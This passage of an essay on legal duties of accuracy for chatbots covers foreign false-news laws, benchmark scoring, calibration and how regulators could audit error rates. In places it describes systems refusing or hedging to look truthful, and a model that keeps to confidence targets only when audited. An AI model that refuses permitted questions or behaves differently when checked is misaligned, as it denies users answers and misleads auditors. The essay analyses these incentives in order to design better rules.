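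When science is disputed, a court can often check a description of the evidence even if it cannot check the conclusion. It can check "Three large trials found no benefit" by reading the trials, but "The supplement does not work" may go further than the trials justify. A duty could therefore require a chatbot to report the state of the evidence correctly without requiring it to decide which side is right. Somebody would still have to decide when a dispute is real, since a few dissenters can make almost any question seem unsettled.

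Predictions resemble the opinions in *Omnicare*. A forecast can turn out wrong without having been careless, but one that cites a nonexistent government announcement contains a false statement of fact when it is made. For fiction, the user's request matters more than the output's wording. In its 2026 draft policy on AI accuracy, the US Federal Trade Commission recognizes that users may ask for deliberately inaccurate output, for instance for entertainment, as Zweifel-Keegan notes in *Consumers deserve the truth about AI systems*.

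A single answer can contain several of these kinds of claim. "The fares are unfair because they doubled last year" combines a value judgement with a factual claim that can be checked against records. If the fares rose by only 10%, the factual claim is false whether or not one agrees with the judgement.

### The accuracy paradox

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and colleagues argue that this focus on checkable facts is itself a risk. They say truth also depends on context and justification, so a model can combine accurate statements into a misleading answer. For instance, a chatbot could correctly list every benefit of a medicine but omit the one side effect that matters to the person asking.

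Li and colleagues worry mainly about the accuracy paradox, in which users check a system less as it improves. Even if only 0.1% or 0.2% of answers in law or medicine are wrong, users will struggle to tell which ones. They also argue that pressure for accuracy can reward confident, fluent writing, which people mistake for reliability.

A numerical example shows how the paradox could occur. Suppose a chatbot gets 100 of every 1,000 answers wrong, and users check 90% of its answers and catch every error in the answers they check. On average, they miss 10 errors. If a better model makes only 20 errors per 1,000 answers but users check just 40% of its answers, they miss 12, so they are slightly worse off.

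The result depends on users having been very careful to begin with. If they had checked only half of the first model's answers, they would have missed 50 errors. With the second model, they could miss at most 20, even if they stopped checking altogether. People who ask a chatbot casual questions probably check fewer than nine answers in ten, so greater accuracy should usually reduce the number of errors they believe. The paradox matters more for professionals such as lawyers, who are supposed to verify everything. Users who trust a chatbot more may also ask it about more serious matters, and fewer errors could then cause more harm. Li and colleagues' argument is mainly conceptual, and they do not measure the net effect.

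They also say that a test of accuracy can miss answers that are "not inaccurate" but still steer the reader. A model can put one option first, play down an opposing view or present a disputed opinion as a consensus without stating a falsehood. One user reported that ChatGPT recommended a nutrition program, with a working link, during a conversation about sushi. An OpenAI engineer attributed such cases to hallucination. Whatever the cause, a recommendation with a correct product name, price and link would pass a test of accuracy.

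Accuracy rules could also narrow public debate. People often disagree about the right answer in politics, history and ethics, and Li and colleagues expect developers who fear legal trouble to favor the dominant view. They cite evidence that AI can make writing more uniform. In a 2024 experiment with 293 authors, stories written with AI help were more fluent but more alike. The experiment did not test an accuracy rule, so it supports the general worry about uniformity more than the claim that regulation would cause it.

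Lawmakers can answer part of this criticism by limiting the duty to claims that evidence can prove false. No answer on whether a tax is fair could then breach the duty, so a developer would have no legal reason to make its model choose a side. The model would still have to state the tax rate correctly. Under *Milkovich*, defamation law already limits liability in a similar way.

The limit does not help with the sushi conversation or with a medicine's missing side effect. A rule on misleading omissions, similar to the one in *Omnicare*, could cover the side effect, because a reasonable customer would expect to hear about it. A rule requiring labels on paid recommendations would address hidden advertising more directly than a rule about truth. Li and colleagues want regulators to combine improvements in accuracy with other protections, which is compatible with a narrow duty. Their argument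 is a stronger objection to a legislature treating a high accuracy score as proof that a system is safe.

### Who decides what is false?

Even a narrow duty gives somebody the power to rule that a claim is false. Laws in Canada, Singapore and India have given this power to different people, with different results. All three concern what people publish or share, but they show what can go wrong with a similar rule for chatbots.

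Canada's Criminal Code made it an offence to publish a statement the publisher knew was false and that was likely to harm "a public interest". The maximum sentence was two years in prison. The offence descended from an English statute of 1275, which was meant to stop false stories from causing conflict between the king, his people and the "Great Men of the Realm". Prosecutors used the offence against Ernst Zundel, who had published a pamphlet denying the Holocaust. The Supreme Court of Canada struck it down by four votes to three in *R. v. Zundel* (1992).

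Zundel's central claim was clearly false, and the trial judge had told the jury that no reasonable person could dispute the Nazis' mass murder of Europe's Jews. Justice Beverley McLachlin, writing for the majority, worried that jurors given such an instruction could reason that everyone knows the claim is false, so the accused must have known it too. She also thought that a jury might treat an unpopular opinion as a false fact on matters where the public has settled views.

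The dissenting judges replied that courts decide every day whether statements are true, and that reliable documents can settle historical facts too. In their view, Zundel had misrepresented his sources and invented basic facts, which went beyond interpreting history differently. The prosecution also had to prove every part of the offence, so any uncertainty would help the accused.

The dissent has the better argument about falsity, at least for events as well documented as the Holocaust. The majority's argument was stronger on the phrase "a public interest", which it considered the law's greatest danger. The Criminal Code did not define the phrase, and it could cover almost any controversial claim. A duty for chatbots would have the same weakness if it prohibited "harmful falsehoods" without specifying the harm. A prohibition on false statements about drug interactions that could injure a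 patient would be much easier to follow.

Singapore's *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019* (2019), known as POFMA, is more specific. It defines a statement of fact as one that a reasonable person would take as a representation of fact. It lists the public interests that justify action, including national security, public health and preventing any influence on the outcome of an election. The last is preventing a loss of public confidence in the government, so a minister can act against a false statement because it damages trust in the minister's own department.

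POFMA defines "false" as "false or misleading, whether wholly or in part". This definition doesn't explain how to establish falsity, and the words "in part" leave less room for small errors than the doctrine of substantial truth does. Singapore's Ministry of Law reads the definition more narrowly in its *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act FAQ*. It says that a statement must still be false, and that "misleading" refers to statements that become false because of what they omit. People trying to comply might prefer that the Act itself state this limit.

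Under POFMA, a minister decides first, and anyone who disagrees can appeal to a court. Any minister can order the correction or removal of a falsehood that affects their policy area. The ministry points out that courts have the final say and that the government already had broader powers to remove material, without this right of appeal. These are real safeguards, but a ministry's critic still has the trouble and expense of going to court.

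The Act could also cover chatbots. It treats a statement as communicated in Singapore if even one user there can access it over the internet, and it defines a statement broadly enough to include any words. A chatbot's answer seems to meet both conditions. The criminal offence would be harder to apply because it requires a person who knew or had reason to believe that the statement was false, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act*. A developer usually does not see an answer before the user does.

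India's government gave itself a more direct role. A 2023 rule required online platforms to make reasonable efforts to keep users from sharing information about the central government's business that the government's own Fact Check Unit had identified as "fake or false or misleading" (quoted in Supreme Court of India, 2024). A platform that left flagged content online would lose its "safe harbour", the protection from liability for what its users post, as LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Agrees To Hear Union's Challenge* explains.

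The comedian Kunal Kamra and several media associations challenged the rule in the Bombay High Court. Two judges disagreed in early 2024, so the chief justice appointed a third, Justice A. S. Chandurkar, to break the tie. He struck the rule down in September 2024. According to The Tribune, he found the undefined words "fake or false or misleading" vague and overbroad, and objected that the unit would make the government a judge in its own case. BOOM's *Bombay HC Strikes Down Centres Plan For Fact-Check Unit* (2024) reports that he also rejected the idea that citizens have a right to receive only true information, which the government could use as a basis for such a power.

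The government appealed. At a hearing in March 2026, the challengers asked who decides whether content is fake. The government answered, "when we see it, we know it is fake", according to The Wire. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the appeal but let the High Court's ruling stand in the meantime. The appeal was still pending in the summer of 2026, according to The Tech Trace's *SC stays challenges to Section 79(3)(b) content takedown regime*.

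Vague wording and a biased judge are separate problems, and fixing one does not fix the other. A precise definition of "false" would not have made the Fact Check Unit impartial about the government's own record, and an independent unit would still have had to guess what "misleading" meant. Bias is more dangerous with chatbots than with individual posts, because an order to one developer could change the answer that millions of people receive. A medicines agency can reasonably maintain the list of dangerous drug combinations that a court uses to check the pharmacy's chatbot, but someone else should decide whether a chatbot's account of the agency's own mistakes is false.

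## Why does a rule against falsehood reward refusing and hedging?

Even a precise rule applied by an impartial judge covers only the false statements a chatbot makes. A developer can reduce the number of false statements by improving the model's answers or by training it to give fewer answers, and the second is usually cheaper. Researchers who tried to measure truthfulness ran into this problem years before legislators did.

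### "No comment" counts as truthful

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. One is "What happens if you smash a mirror?" The largest version of GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, answered that you will have seven years of bad luck, while the smallest answered, "You smash a mirror."

Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if and only if it avoids asserting a false statement. If the question is what happens when you smash a mirror, "You smash a mirror" qualifies. So do "I don't know" and "No comment", even if the model could have given the right answer. A model that answered "No comment" to every question would be perfectly truthful, so they also scored whether each answer was informative, meaning that it reduced the uncertainty the question raised.

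The best model, GPT-3 with instructions that encouraged true answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%. Its answers to the other 37% were truthful but uninformative. A human participant with internet access was truthful on 94% and both truthful and informative on 87%. Changing the instructions greatly affected how often GPT-3 was truthful but not how often it was both truthful and informative, so the gains in truthfulness came mostly from evasive answers.

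Although these models are obsolete, a statute that did nothing but prohibit false output would still use this definition, and a developer could comply by rewording its instructions in the same way.

### Most tests reward guessing

The tests that developers use to compare their models usually have the opposite fault, because they reward guessing. A right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. A model with a 25% chance of being right therefore earns a quarter of a point on average by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that declining to answer is never the best response under such grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

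"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular tests and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but under its instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains invented details. Suppose one model always signals its uncertainty correctly, and another is identical except that it guesses whenever it is unsure. The guessing model will score higher on most tests, so a developer that trains for high scores will tend to produce a model that guesses. Web search does not remove this incentive, because guessing can still raise the score when the search fails to settle the question.

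A legal ban on falsehood has the opposite effect. It penalizes wrong answers but gives no credit for right ones, so answering when the model is uncertain carries legal risk and no legal benefit. Companies earn money from useful answers, which weakens this incentive to refuse. Suppose each right answer earns the company one cent and each false answer brings a fine of one dollar. Answering then pays only if the model is more than 99% likely to be right. The size of the fine sets this threshold, even if legislators never considered it.

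Selective refusal is a more realistic danger than total refusal, because few customers would pay for a chatbot that refused everything. A pharmacy could let its chatbot talk freely about opening hours but have it decline every question about drug interactions. Those are the answers customers most need, but the pharmacy would withhold them because they are also the ones that lead to lawsuits.

### Three ways to count errors

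Suppose a regulator asks three systems the same 100 questions. System A answers 60 correctly and 20 wrongly, and declines 20. System B answers 5 correctly and 4 wrongly, and declines 91. System C declines all 100.

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers among all questions | 20% | 4% | 0% |
| False answers among answers given | 25% | 44% | Undefined |
| False answers among questions not answered correctly | 50% | 4% | 0% |

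If the law limits false answers to 5% of all questions, B and C comply and A does not. If it limits them to 30% of the answers given, A complies and B does not. C has no error rate under this second limit because it gave no answers, so the law would have to specify whether it complies.

The share of all questions that get a false answer shows how many falsehoods a system produces. The share of given answers that are false matters most to a user deciding whether to believe an answer. The last row shows how readily a system guesses when it does not know. By that measure, B looks almost as safe as C, although nearly half of B's answers are false.

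On each of these measures, A's 60 right answers help it only by not being errors. A regulator who wants useful systems has to reward right answers as well as penalize wrong ones.

### A price for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose that test instructions state a confidence target, *t*, and tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds *t*. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

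The penalty follows from the target. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

Answering beats declining when this is greater than zero. Multiplying by (1 − *t*) gives *p*(1 − *t*) > *t*(1 − *p*), and adding *pt* to both sides leaves *p* > *t*. To get the highest score, a model should therefore answer exactly when its confidence exceeds the target. The penalty is 1 point at a target of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. (The paper prints 2 at 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) Several large exams have penalized wrong answers similarly, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT.

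The three systems then score as follows.

| Confidence target | Penalty for a wrong answer | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 40 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0 | −7 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −120 | −31 | 0 |

A is far ahead at a target of 0.5, ties with the silent system at 0.75 and comes last at 0.9, although its answers are the same throughout. Its rank changes because each target sets how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Choosing the target is a policy decision that testing cannot settle. A target of 0.5 might suit an assistant that identifies old films, while 0.9 could be too low for one that advises on medicines.

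Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty for a wrong answer would reflect the likely harm, but consider this impractical for general tests because harm depends on the question, the product and the users. But a legislature regulating a single use, such as advice on drug interactions, could at least decide whether wrongly calling a combination safe is closer to ten or a hundred times as bad as giving no answer.

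A could avoid scoring −120 if it could tell which of its answers were likely to be right. Suppose it is 95% confident on 40 of the questions it answered and gets 38 right, and is 55% confident on the other 40 and gets 22 right. With a stated target of 0.9, it should give only the 95% confident answers. It would then have 38 right and 2 wrong, for a score of 20.

The target therefore has to be explicit. A single model can do well at every target if it knows which one applies and can judge its own confidence. If the penalty is hidden, no model that makes mistakes can be best for every possible penalty. The ability to adjust to a stated target is called "behavioral calibration". An auditor can test it without looking inside the model, by repeating the questions with different targets and comparing the rates of right and wrong answers.

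### How often leading models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes Artificial Analysis's knowledge test, which is designed around the same idea. The model receives short factual questions on subjects such as law, health and engineering, without access to search. It is told that it should answer only if it is confident and that declining is better than being wrong. Another model then compares each reply with a reference answer. For example, on a question about how much heat a ton of coal coke produces, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model cannot be certain without a source counts as not attempted.

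The main score is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones, per 100 questions, which is equivalent to a confidence target of 0.5. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models tested in 2025. Every model tested attempted at least 42% of the questions, and all but one attempted at least 65%.

The test's "hallucination rate" has an exact definition:

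incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

"Hallucination" here means an answer that conflicts with the reference answer. The rate's denominator excludes correct answers, so the rate corresponds to the last row in the comparison of A, B and C. The rate is easy to confuse with how often a model is wrong. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a newsletter article from DeepLearning.AI, describes it as incorrect answers divided by total answers. The article then gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a rate of 88%, which is impossible under that definition because at most 46% of the answers could be wrong.

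The choice of measure also affects how real models compare, as two Anthropic models from 2025 show. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 26% of the rest (its hallucination rate), or about 22% of all questions. Claude 4.1 Opus was right on 36% of all questions and wrong on about 31%. Haiku therefore produced fewer falsehoods per question, but a larger share of the answers it gave were wrong (58%, compared with 46% for Opus, leaving aside partially correct answers).

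The next table gives results from late 2026 on version 1.1 of the test. Claude Fable 5.2's accuracy and net score come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The rate for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the figures for the other three models come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Values marked "about" are calculated from the published scores. Astra's accuracy is a range because only its rank is known, which is second to Fable 5.2.

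| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, per 100 questions | Declined or partially correct, per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | About 57% | About 12 | About 9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 65–79% | 59% | 12–21 | 9–14 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 65% | 50% | About 17 | About 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | About 5 | About 37 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | About 2 | About 50 |

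Astra's 59% is roughly three to five times its actual share of false answers. Fable 5.2 has a similar rate because the denominator includes only the questions it doesn't get right, which are few, and it guesses on most of them. Argon produces the fewest falsehoods but leaves about half of the questions without a full answer. A law that limited false answers to 5% of these questions would permit both Gemini models and prohibit the model that answers the most questions correctly.

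Even when a score combines right and wrong answers, two models can score about the same although one is wrong much more often. On an older set of questions, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 43 points and Argon 42. Astra was right on 63% and wrong on about 19%, while Argon was right on 50% and wrong on about 8%. If a wrong answer lost 3 points instead of 1 and both models answered as before, Astra would score about 6 and Argon about 28.

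A developer can sometimes reduce guessing without losing right answers. When OpenAI replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra, the hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51% and accuracy rose by 4 points, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). But Google's Argon was 5 points less accurate on the older questions than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, even though Argon scored much higher on Artificial Analysis's overall index. Argon may have declined some questions that it would have answered correctly.

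The published rates do not show whether Argon is too cautious. A tester could find out by asking the declined questions again and requiring an answer. If the target accuracy is 75% and the model gets 85% of these forced answers right, it has been refusing too often. If it gets 20% right, most of the refusals were sound. Testing for excessive refusal this way requires someone to choose the target first.

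The results also depend on how the company runs the model. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate is 11% at its high reasoning setting and 4% at its medium one, so the same model could meet a legal limit at one setting and exceed it at the other.

Artificial Analysis chose to count accuracy for 10% of its overall index and the absence of hallucination for 5%, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Under those weights, System A would earn 8.5 of the 15 available points, B 5.3 and C 5. C, which answers nothing, would get a third of the points and score almost as high as B.

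### Hedging

A chatbot that has to reply can still avoid falsehood by weakening its claims. "These medicines may be safe together" is hard to prove false even if the combination is dangerous, because it is only a claim about what is possible. "Some say they are safe" is true if anyone has said so. The chatbot can also be vague. Kalai and colleagues contrast a bluff such as "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn", which is far more likely to be right. A standing notice that the chatbot makes mistakes hedges every answer, though courts have to decide whether it works as a defense.

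Hedging can do more harm than refusing. A customer who gets no answer knows that she still has to ask somebody. If she reads that taking two pills together "may be safe", she might wrongly conclude that it is safe and take both, even though a court cannot call that sentence false.

A ban on hedging would be worse, because the evidence is often uncertain and "may" is then the accurate word. But "may" can describe a 2% chance or a 98% chance. A stated probability is more specific, and it can be checked across many claims. If the city's assistant says "There is a 90% chance that the last ferry leaves at 21:30", no single departure can prove that estimate wrong. But if it makes 1,000 claims at 90% confidence, about 900 should be right. If only 600 are, its stated confidence was too high.

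The Brier score turns this into a grade. For each claim, the tester takes the stated probability, subtracts 1 if the claim was right or 0 if it was wrong, and squares the result. The score is the average of these squares over all claims, so lower is better and zero is perfect.

Always saying "50%" earns 0.25, because the difference is one half every time. A system that says "90%" and is right nine times out of ten earns

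0.9 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.1 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.009 + 0.081 = 0.09.

The same system's score would worsen to 0.10 if it always claimed to be 100% sure, and to 0.18 if it hedged and always said "60%". It gets the best score by stating the confidence that its record justifies, so the score penalizes both overconfidence and hedging.

Developers can use the same formula in training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports that rewarding only right answers in training often damages calibration and leads to more wrong answers on other kinds of task. The researchers instead had models state a numerical confidence after reasoning, and rewarded them for both correctness and a good Brier score. Both accuracy and calibration improved. The reward for correctness is essential because, with the Brier score alone, a model could give an answer it expected to be wrong,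 state a confidence of 0% and receive a perfect score.

Stated probabilities fit a system duty much better than a statement duty. The customer who fell ill after relying on a "90%" claim about her medicines cannot show that the number was wrong, because one in ten such claims should turn out false. A regulator with thousands of claims can check whether those given 90% were true about 90% of the time.

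Numerical confidence levels also sound odd in conversation. Kalai and colleagues give the example "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th." A regulator could instead fix the meaning of a few ordinary words for a particular use, so that "likely" from a chatbot means a probability of at least 75%. Testers could then score the words as if they were numbers, provided users understood them the same way.

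### Remedies and ways around them

A legislature could set a coverage floor, a minimum share of questions that a system must answer. A floor alone brings back the incentive to guess. Suppose the floor is 50% and System B must answer 41 more of its 100 questions to comply. If it gets about one in ten of these right, it adds 4 right answers and 37 wrong ones, and its falsehoods rise from 4 to 41.

A required minimum of right answers is harder to exploit. If the law required at least 50 right answers and allowed no more than 20 wrong ones, A would pass and both B and C would fail. B could not reach 50 by guessing without giving more than 20 wrong answers. But if the law measured only the average over all questions, the pharmacy's chatbot could still pass by answering everything about opening hours and nothing about medicines. The minimum would have to apply to each subject separately, and the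 law could not let the company decide which questions are "out of scope".

Another remedy is to test whether answers are useful. The informativeness score from Lin and colleagues was an early version, but it ignores truth, so a model can score well by confidently making things up. The best version of GPT-3 gave answers that were informative but false 42% of the time.

Later tests often list the facts that a good answer should contain, so they can detect omissions that a count of falsehoods would miss. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a test of questions about software because it was more likely to leave out key facts. A developer could raise the score by having the model write down everything that might be on the list, but this would make it harder for readers to find the warning they needed.

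One way to discourage this is to combine the two tests. Artificial Analysis and the legal software company Harvey built a benchmark of legal work that grades each document against a list of criteria, then checks it against the task's source documents. Work that meets every criterion but contains a material hallucination receives no credit. This rule is severe and depends heavily on what counts as "material", but it makes padding risky.

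Calibration can also be manipulated. A system that is right 70% of the time and attaches "70%" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its users learn nothing about which answers to trust. The Brier score, where lower is better, partly corrects this. That system would score 0.21, while one that could divide the same answers into two equal groups, one 95% likely to be right and the other 45%, would score about 0.15.

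A company could still improve its chatbot's Brier score by padding answers with truisms, such as "ferries travel on water." If the chatbot makes one claim with 50% confidence and adds nine truisms with 100% confidence, its average score is 0.025, which is better than the careful system's 0.09. Testers can prevent this by choosing the questions themselves and scoring only the claim that answers each one.

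Ordinary users also do not state confidence targets when they ask questions. Someone asking about a ferry does not add that the assistant should answer only if it is 75% sure. A model could therefore follow every target stated in an audit and guess freely the rest of the time. A useful rule would require the company to build a target into the product, publish it and show from a sample of real conversations that the model keeps to it.

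### When silence is right

Refusing is sometimes the right response. If a model has no information about a stranger's birthday, "I don't know" is the best answer available. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and declines everything else. It would never invent anything. It would be a poor general assistant, but a pharmacy might reasonably prefer it for checking drug interactions.

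Declining to answer can also send a question to a better source. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with little knowledge but a low hallucination rate may suit products with search tools, because a model that detects when it lacks an answer can pass the question to the tool. A pharmacy's chatbot could likewise refer questions to a pharmacist.

Whether silence is right depends partly on what it costs, which the scoring rule from Kalai and colleagues sets at zero. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs *L* points and silence costs *s*. Answering is then better when *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* > −*s*, which simplifies to

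*p* > (*L* − *s*)/(1 + *L*).

If a wrong answer loses 3 points and silence loses none, the threshold is 75%, as before. If silence loses half a point, the threshold drops to 62.5%. Silence does almost no harm to a customer at the pharmacy counter, because she can ask the pharmacist. It does more harm to someone alone at night who has already taken one of the medicines. If silence did as much harm as a wrong answer, the threshold would be zero and the exam-taker's habit of always guessing would be correct.

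This calculation leaves out reasons not to answer that are unrelated to confidence. A model should usually withhold a private person's home address, even at full confidence, and a developer may block all answers about a particular person. A rule that required an answer whenever the model's confidence was high enough would need exceptions for such cases.

The law could also distinguish between refusals by what they contain. "I can't help with that" gives the customer nothing to act on, while "I found no entry for this combination, so ask a pharmacist before taking both" gives her a next step and a reason. The reason is a claim that someone can check. If the pharmacy's records show that the chatbot had retrieved an entry for those two medicines, the refusal contained a falsehood.

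## Can truthfulness be measured well enough to enforce?

Suppose a law allows a pharmacy's chatbot to give false answers to at most 1% of questions about medicines. To check compliance, an auditor has to choose the questions, split the answers into claims, pick a reference source, label each claim, weigh the errors by severity and estimate the error rate. Choices at every step can change the result, sometimes by far more than one percentage point.

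### Questions and claims

A measured hallucination rate can depend more on the choice of questions than on the choice of model. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, took 300 questions from three widely used test sets, had three small language models answer them, and labeled all 900 answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contradicted the reference answer or contained any false specific detail. Hallucination rates ranged from 38% to 51% across models and from 30% to 72% across test sets. HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, had the highest rate. A company free to pick the test set could more than halve its published rate without changing the model.

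The fairest source of questions for the pharmacy is its own record of what customers ask about medicines. The law must also specify how to count refusals, because they lower some error rates but not others.

The auditor then splits each answer into claims. If every claim has a 1% chance of being false, independently of the rest, an answer with 20 claims has an 18% chance of containing at least one error. The chatbot could therefore meet a 1% limit on false claims but far exceed a 1% limit on answers with an error. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) uses a unit between the two, labeling whole sentences and failing a sentence if any part of it fails.

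Splitting can also change what the chatbot claimed. Liu and colleagues warn against treating "X is likely true" as the same claim as "X is true". Software that drops the word "likely" can turn a careful answer into a false one.

### The answer key

Published tests are scored against answer keys, and those keys contain mistakes. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), researchers looked for mistakes in tests of cybersecurity knowledge by selecting questions on which at least half of the models chose the same answer and the key gave a different one. A model with access to authoritative sources then checked these questions and found the key wrong in 23.8% of them. The share across whole tests is probably much lower, since the researchers checked only suspicious questions.

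Errors in a test's answer key can make a system look worse than it is. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult questions that experts wrote to test leading models. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reports that correcting the exam raised the accuracy of eight models by 7 to 10 percentage points on average, and by 30 to 40 points on the faulty questions. A developer fined for its errors on the original exam would have had good grounds for appeal, because some of those errors came from faults in the exam.

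Some questions have no single right answer because the sources conflict. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) describes a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Its creators dropped 145 of the 1,218 remaining questions when they tried to reconcile conflicting sources. A test can leave such questions out, but the pharmacy's customers will still ask them, so a legal audit needs a policy for handling conflicting sources.

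### People and models as judges

Experts are less reliable at labeling claims than one might expect. Huang and colleagues recruited specialists with PhD-level training to check claims in long AI-written research reports on their own subjects. The researchers hid test claims with known labels among the real ones and warned the experts that full payment depended on passing these hidden tests. The experts labeled only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Four in five test claims contained a planted error, so the experts must have missed at least about a quarter of the errors, even if they also mislabeled every sound claim.

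Experts did much better as reviewers. When an AI verifier disagreed with an existing label, it had to submit evidence, and an expert decided which side had the better case. After four rounds, accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9%. The method misses wrong labels that the verifier also accepts, because nobody reviews them.

Short answers are easier to judge. Two people independently labeled 300 of the answers that Valjakka and colleagues collected, and gave the same label to about nine in ten. Their agreement was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. This is a strong result for such work, but disagreement on about one answer in ten is high when the legal limit is 1%.

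Because human labeling is slow, developers often have a language model judge the answers, and the labels then depend heavily on the judge's instructions. Suppose a model is asked who wrote *Hamlet* and answers "Shakespeare, around 1600", while the answer key says only "Shakespeare". A judge told to flag anything the key does not support will count the date as a hallucination, but a judge told to flag falsehoods will accept it. Valjakka and colleagues tested seven judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. In most cases, telling the judge to look for falsehoods brought its labels closer to the human ones and reduced false alarms. More capable judges were not always less biased.

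Simpler grading software has the same weakness. Some researchers measure how many words an answer shares with the answer key and count it as correct if the score is above a cutoff. Valjakka and colleagues found that the cutoff was 0.3 in some studies and 0.5 in others, so the same answer could pass in one study and fail in another.

Automated labels can be good on a narrow task. In *Peerify* (2026), a test of checking claims from peer reviews of scientific papers, they matched the human consensus on 271 of 300 claims. Elsewhere, they mostly err by marking supported claims as unsupported. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes a human check of VeriScore, a program that compares claims with evidence from the web. Where two human annotators agreed, they confirmed 97% of its "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones.

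An agency could test several automated judges and use the best one, but faulty labels in the test data also affect which one scores highest. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) reports that removing ambiguous examples and correcting wrong labels changed the ranking of four fact-checking models with similar scores. On the ambiguous examples alone, the small model Llama 3.1 8B beat OpenAI's much more capable o1.

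### Severity

Counting errors gives a wrong tablet color the same weight as a wrong dose. Suppose one version of the pharmacy's chatbot makes 100 harmless errors in 10,000 answers, and another makes 20 harmless errors and 2 dangerous ones. The second version makes far fewer errors, but it is worse if a dangerous error counts as much as more than 40 harmless ones. At a weight of 50, for example, its weighted total is 120, compared with 100 for the first version.

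The legislature or a standards body has to set that weight before the audit, because a company that chose it afterward could pick whichever number favored its product. If a company reports only its "severe" errors, the same body also has to define "severe" beforehand, because the published rate depends on that definition.

### From labels to a rate

Even with perfect labels, a sample gives only an estimate. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent answers contain no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, or about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 error-free answers, and showing that it is below 0.001% takes about 300,000.

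The same arithmetic explains why the auditor should sample questions about medicines separately from those about opening hours. If only 15 of the 300 questions concern medicines, answering all 15 correctly shows only that the error rate on medicines is below about 18%.

Most samples will contain some errors. At a true error rate of exactly 1%, 300 answers contain three errors on average. If the auditor finds none, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the chatbot complies. If they find seven or more, the evidence of a breach is equally strong. One to six errors prove neither, and a larger sample would narrow this inconclusive range but not eliminate it. Within the range, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof, as it does when a court cannot establish whether a statement is false.

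The answers also have to be independent of one another. In the original SimpleQA, many questions came from the same source documents, and its revisers removed 1,231 of the 4,326 questions for this reason alone. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.1% on the original test and 55.6% after it was cut to 1,000 questions. Overlapping questions may not change the average score, but they make the sample look larger than it is.

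A company could also repeat the audit until it got a clean sample. A chatbot with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing each time, and just over a 50% chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. An authority therefore needs to see the failed audits as well.

Imperfect labels make low rates much harder to measure. Suppose 1% of claims are false, and an automated checker catches 90% of the false claims but wrongly flags 2% of the correct ones. The measured rate is

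0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.009 + 0.0198 = 0.0288,

or about 2.9%. More than two-thirds of the flagged claims are correct, and a chatbot that never erred would still have a measured rate of 2%.

If the auditor knows how often the checker errs, the true rate can be recovered:

(0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.01.

This correction is sensitive to small errors in the checker's estimated false-alarm rate. If the checker wrongly flags 2.5% of correct claims instead of 2%, the same measurement implies a true error rate of 0.4%, which is within the legal limit, but if it flags 1.5%, the true rate is 1.6% and the chatbot breaks the law. To estimate the false-alarm rate to within half a percentage point, the auditor would have to run the checker on about 3,000 claims that people had already confirmed as correct, ten times the sample in the simple human audit. Having people recheck every claim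 the checker flags is usually cheaper. That removes the false alarms and leaves a measured rate of 0.9%, so the auditor only has to estimate how many errors the checker missed.

### Pieces Technologies

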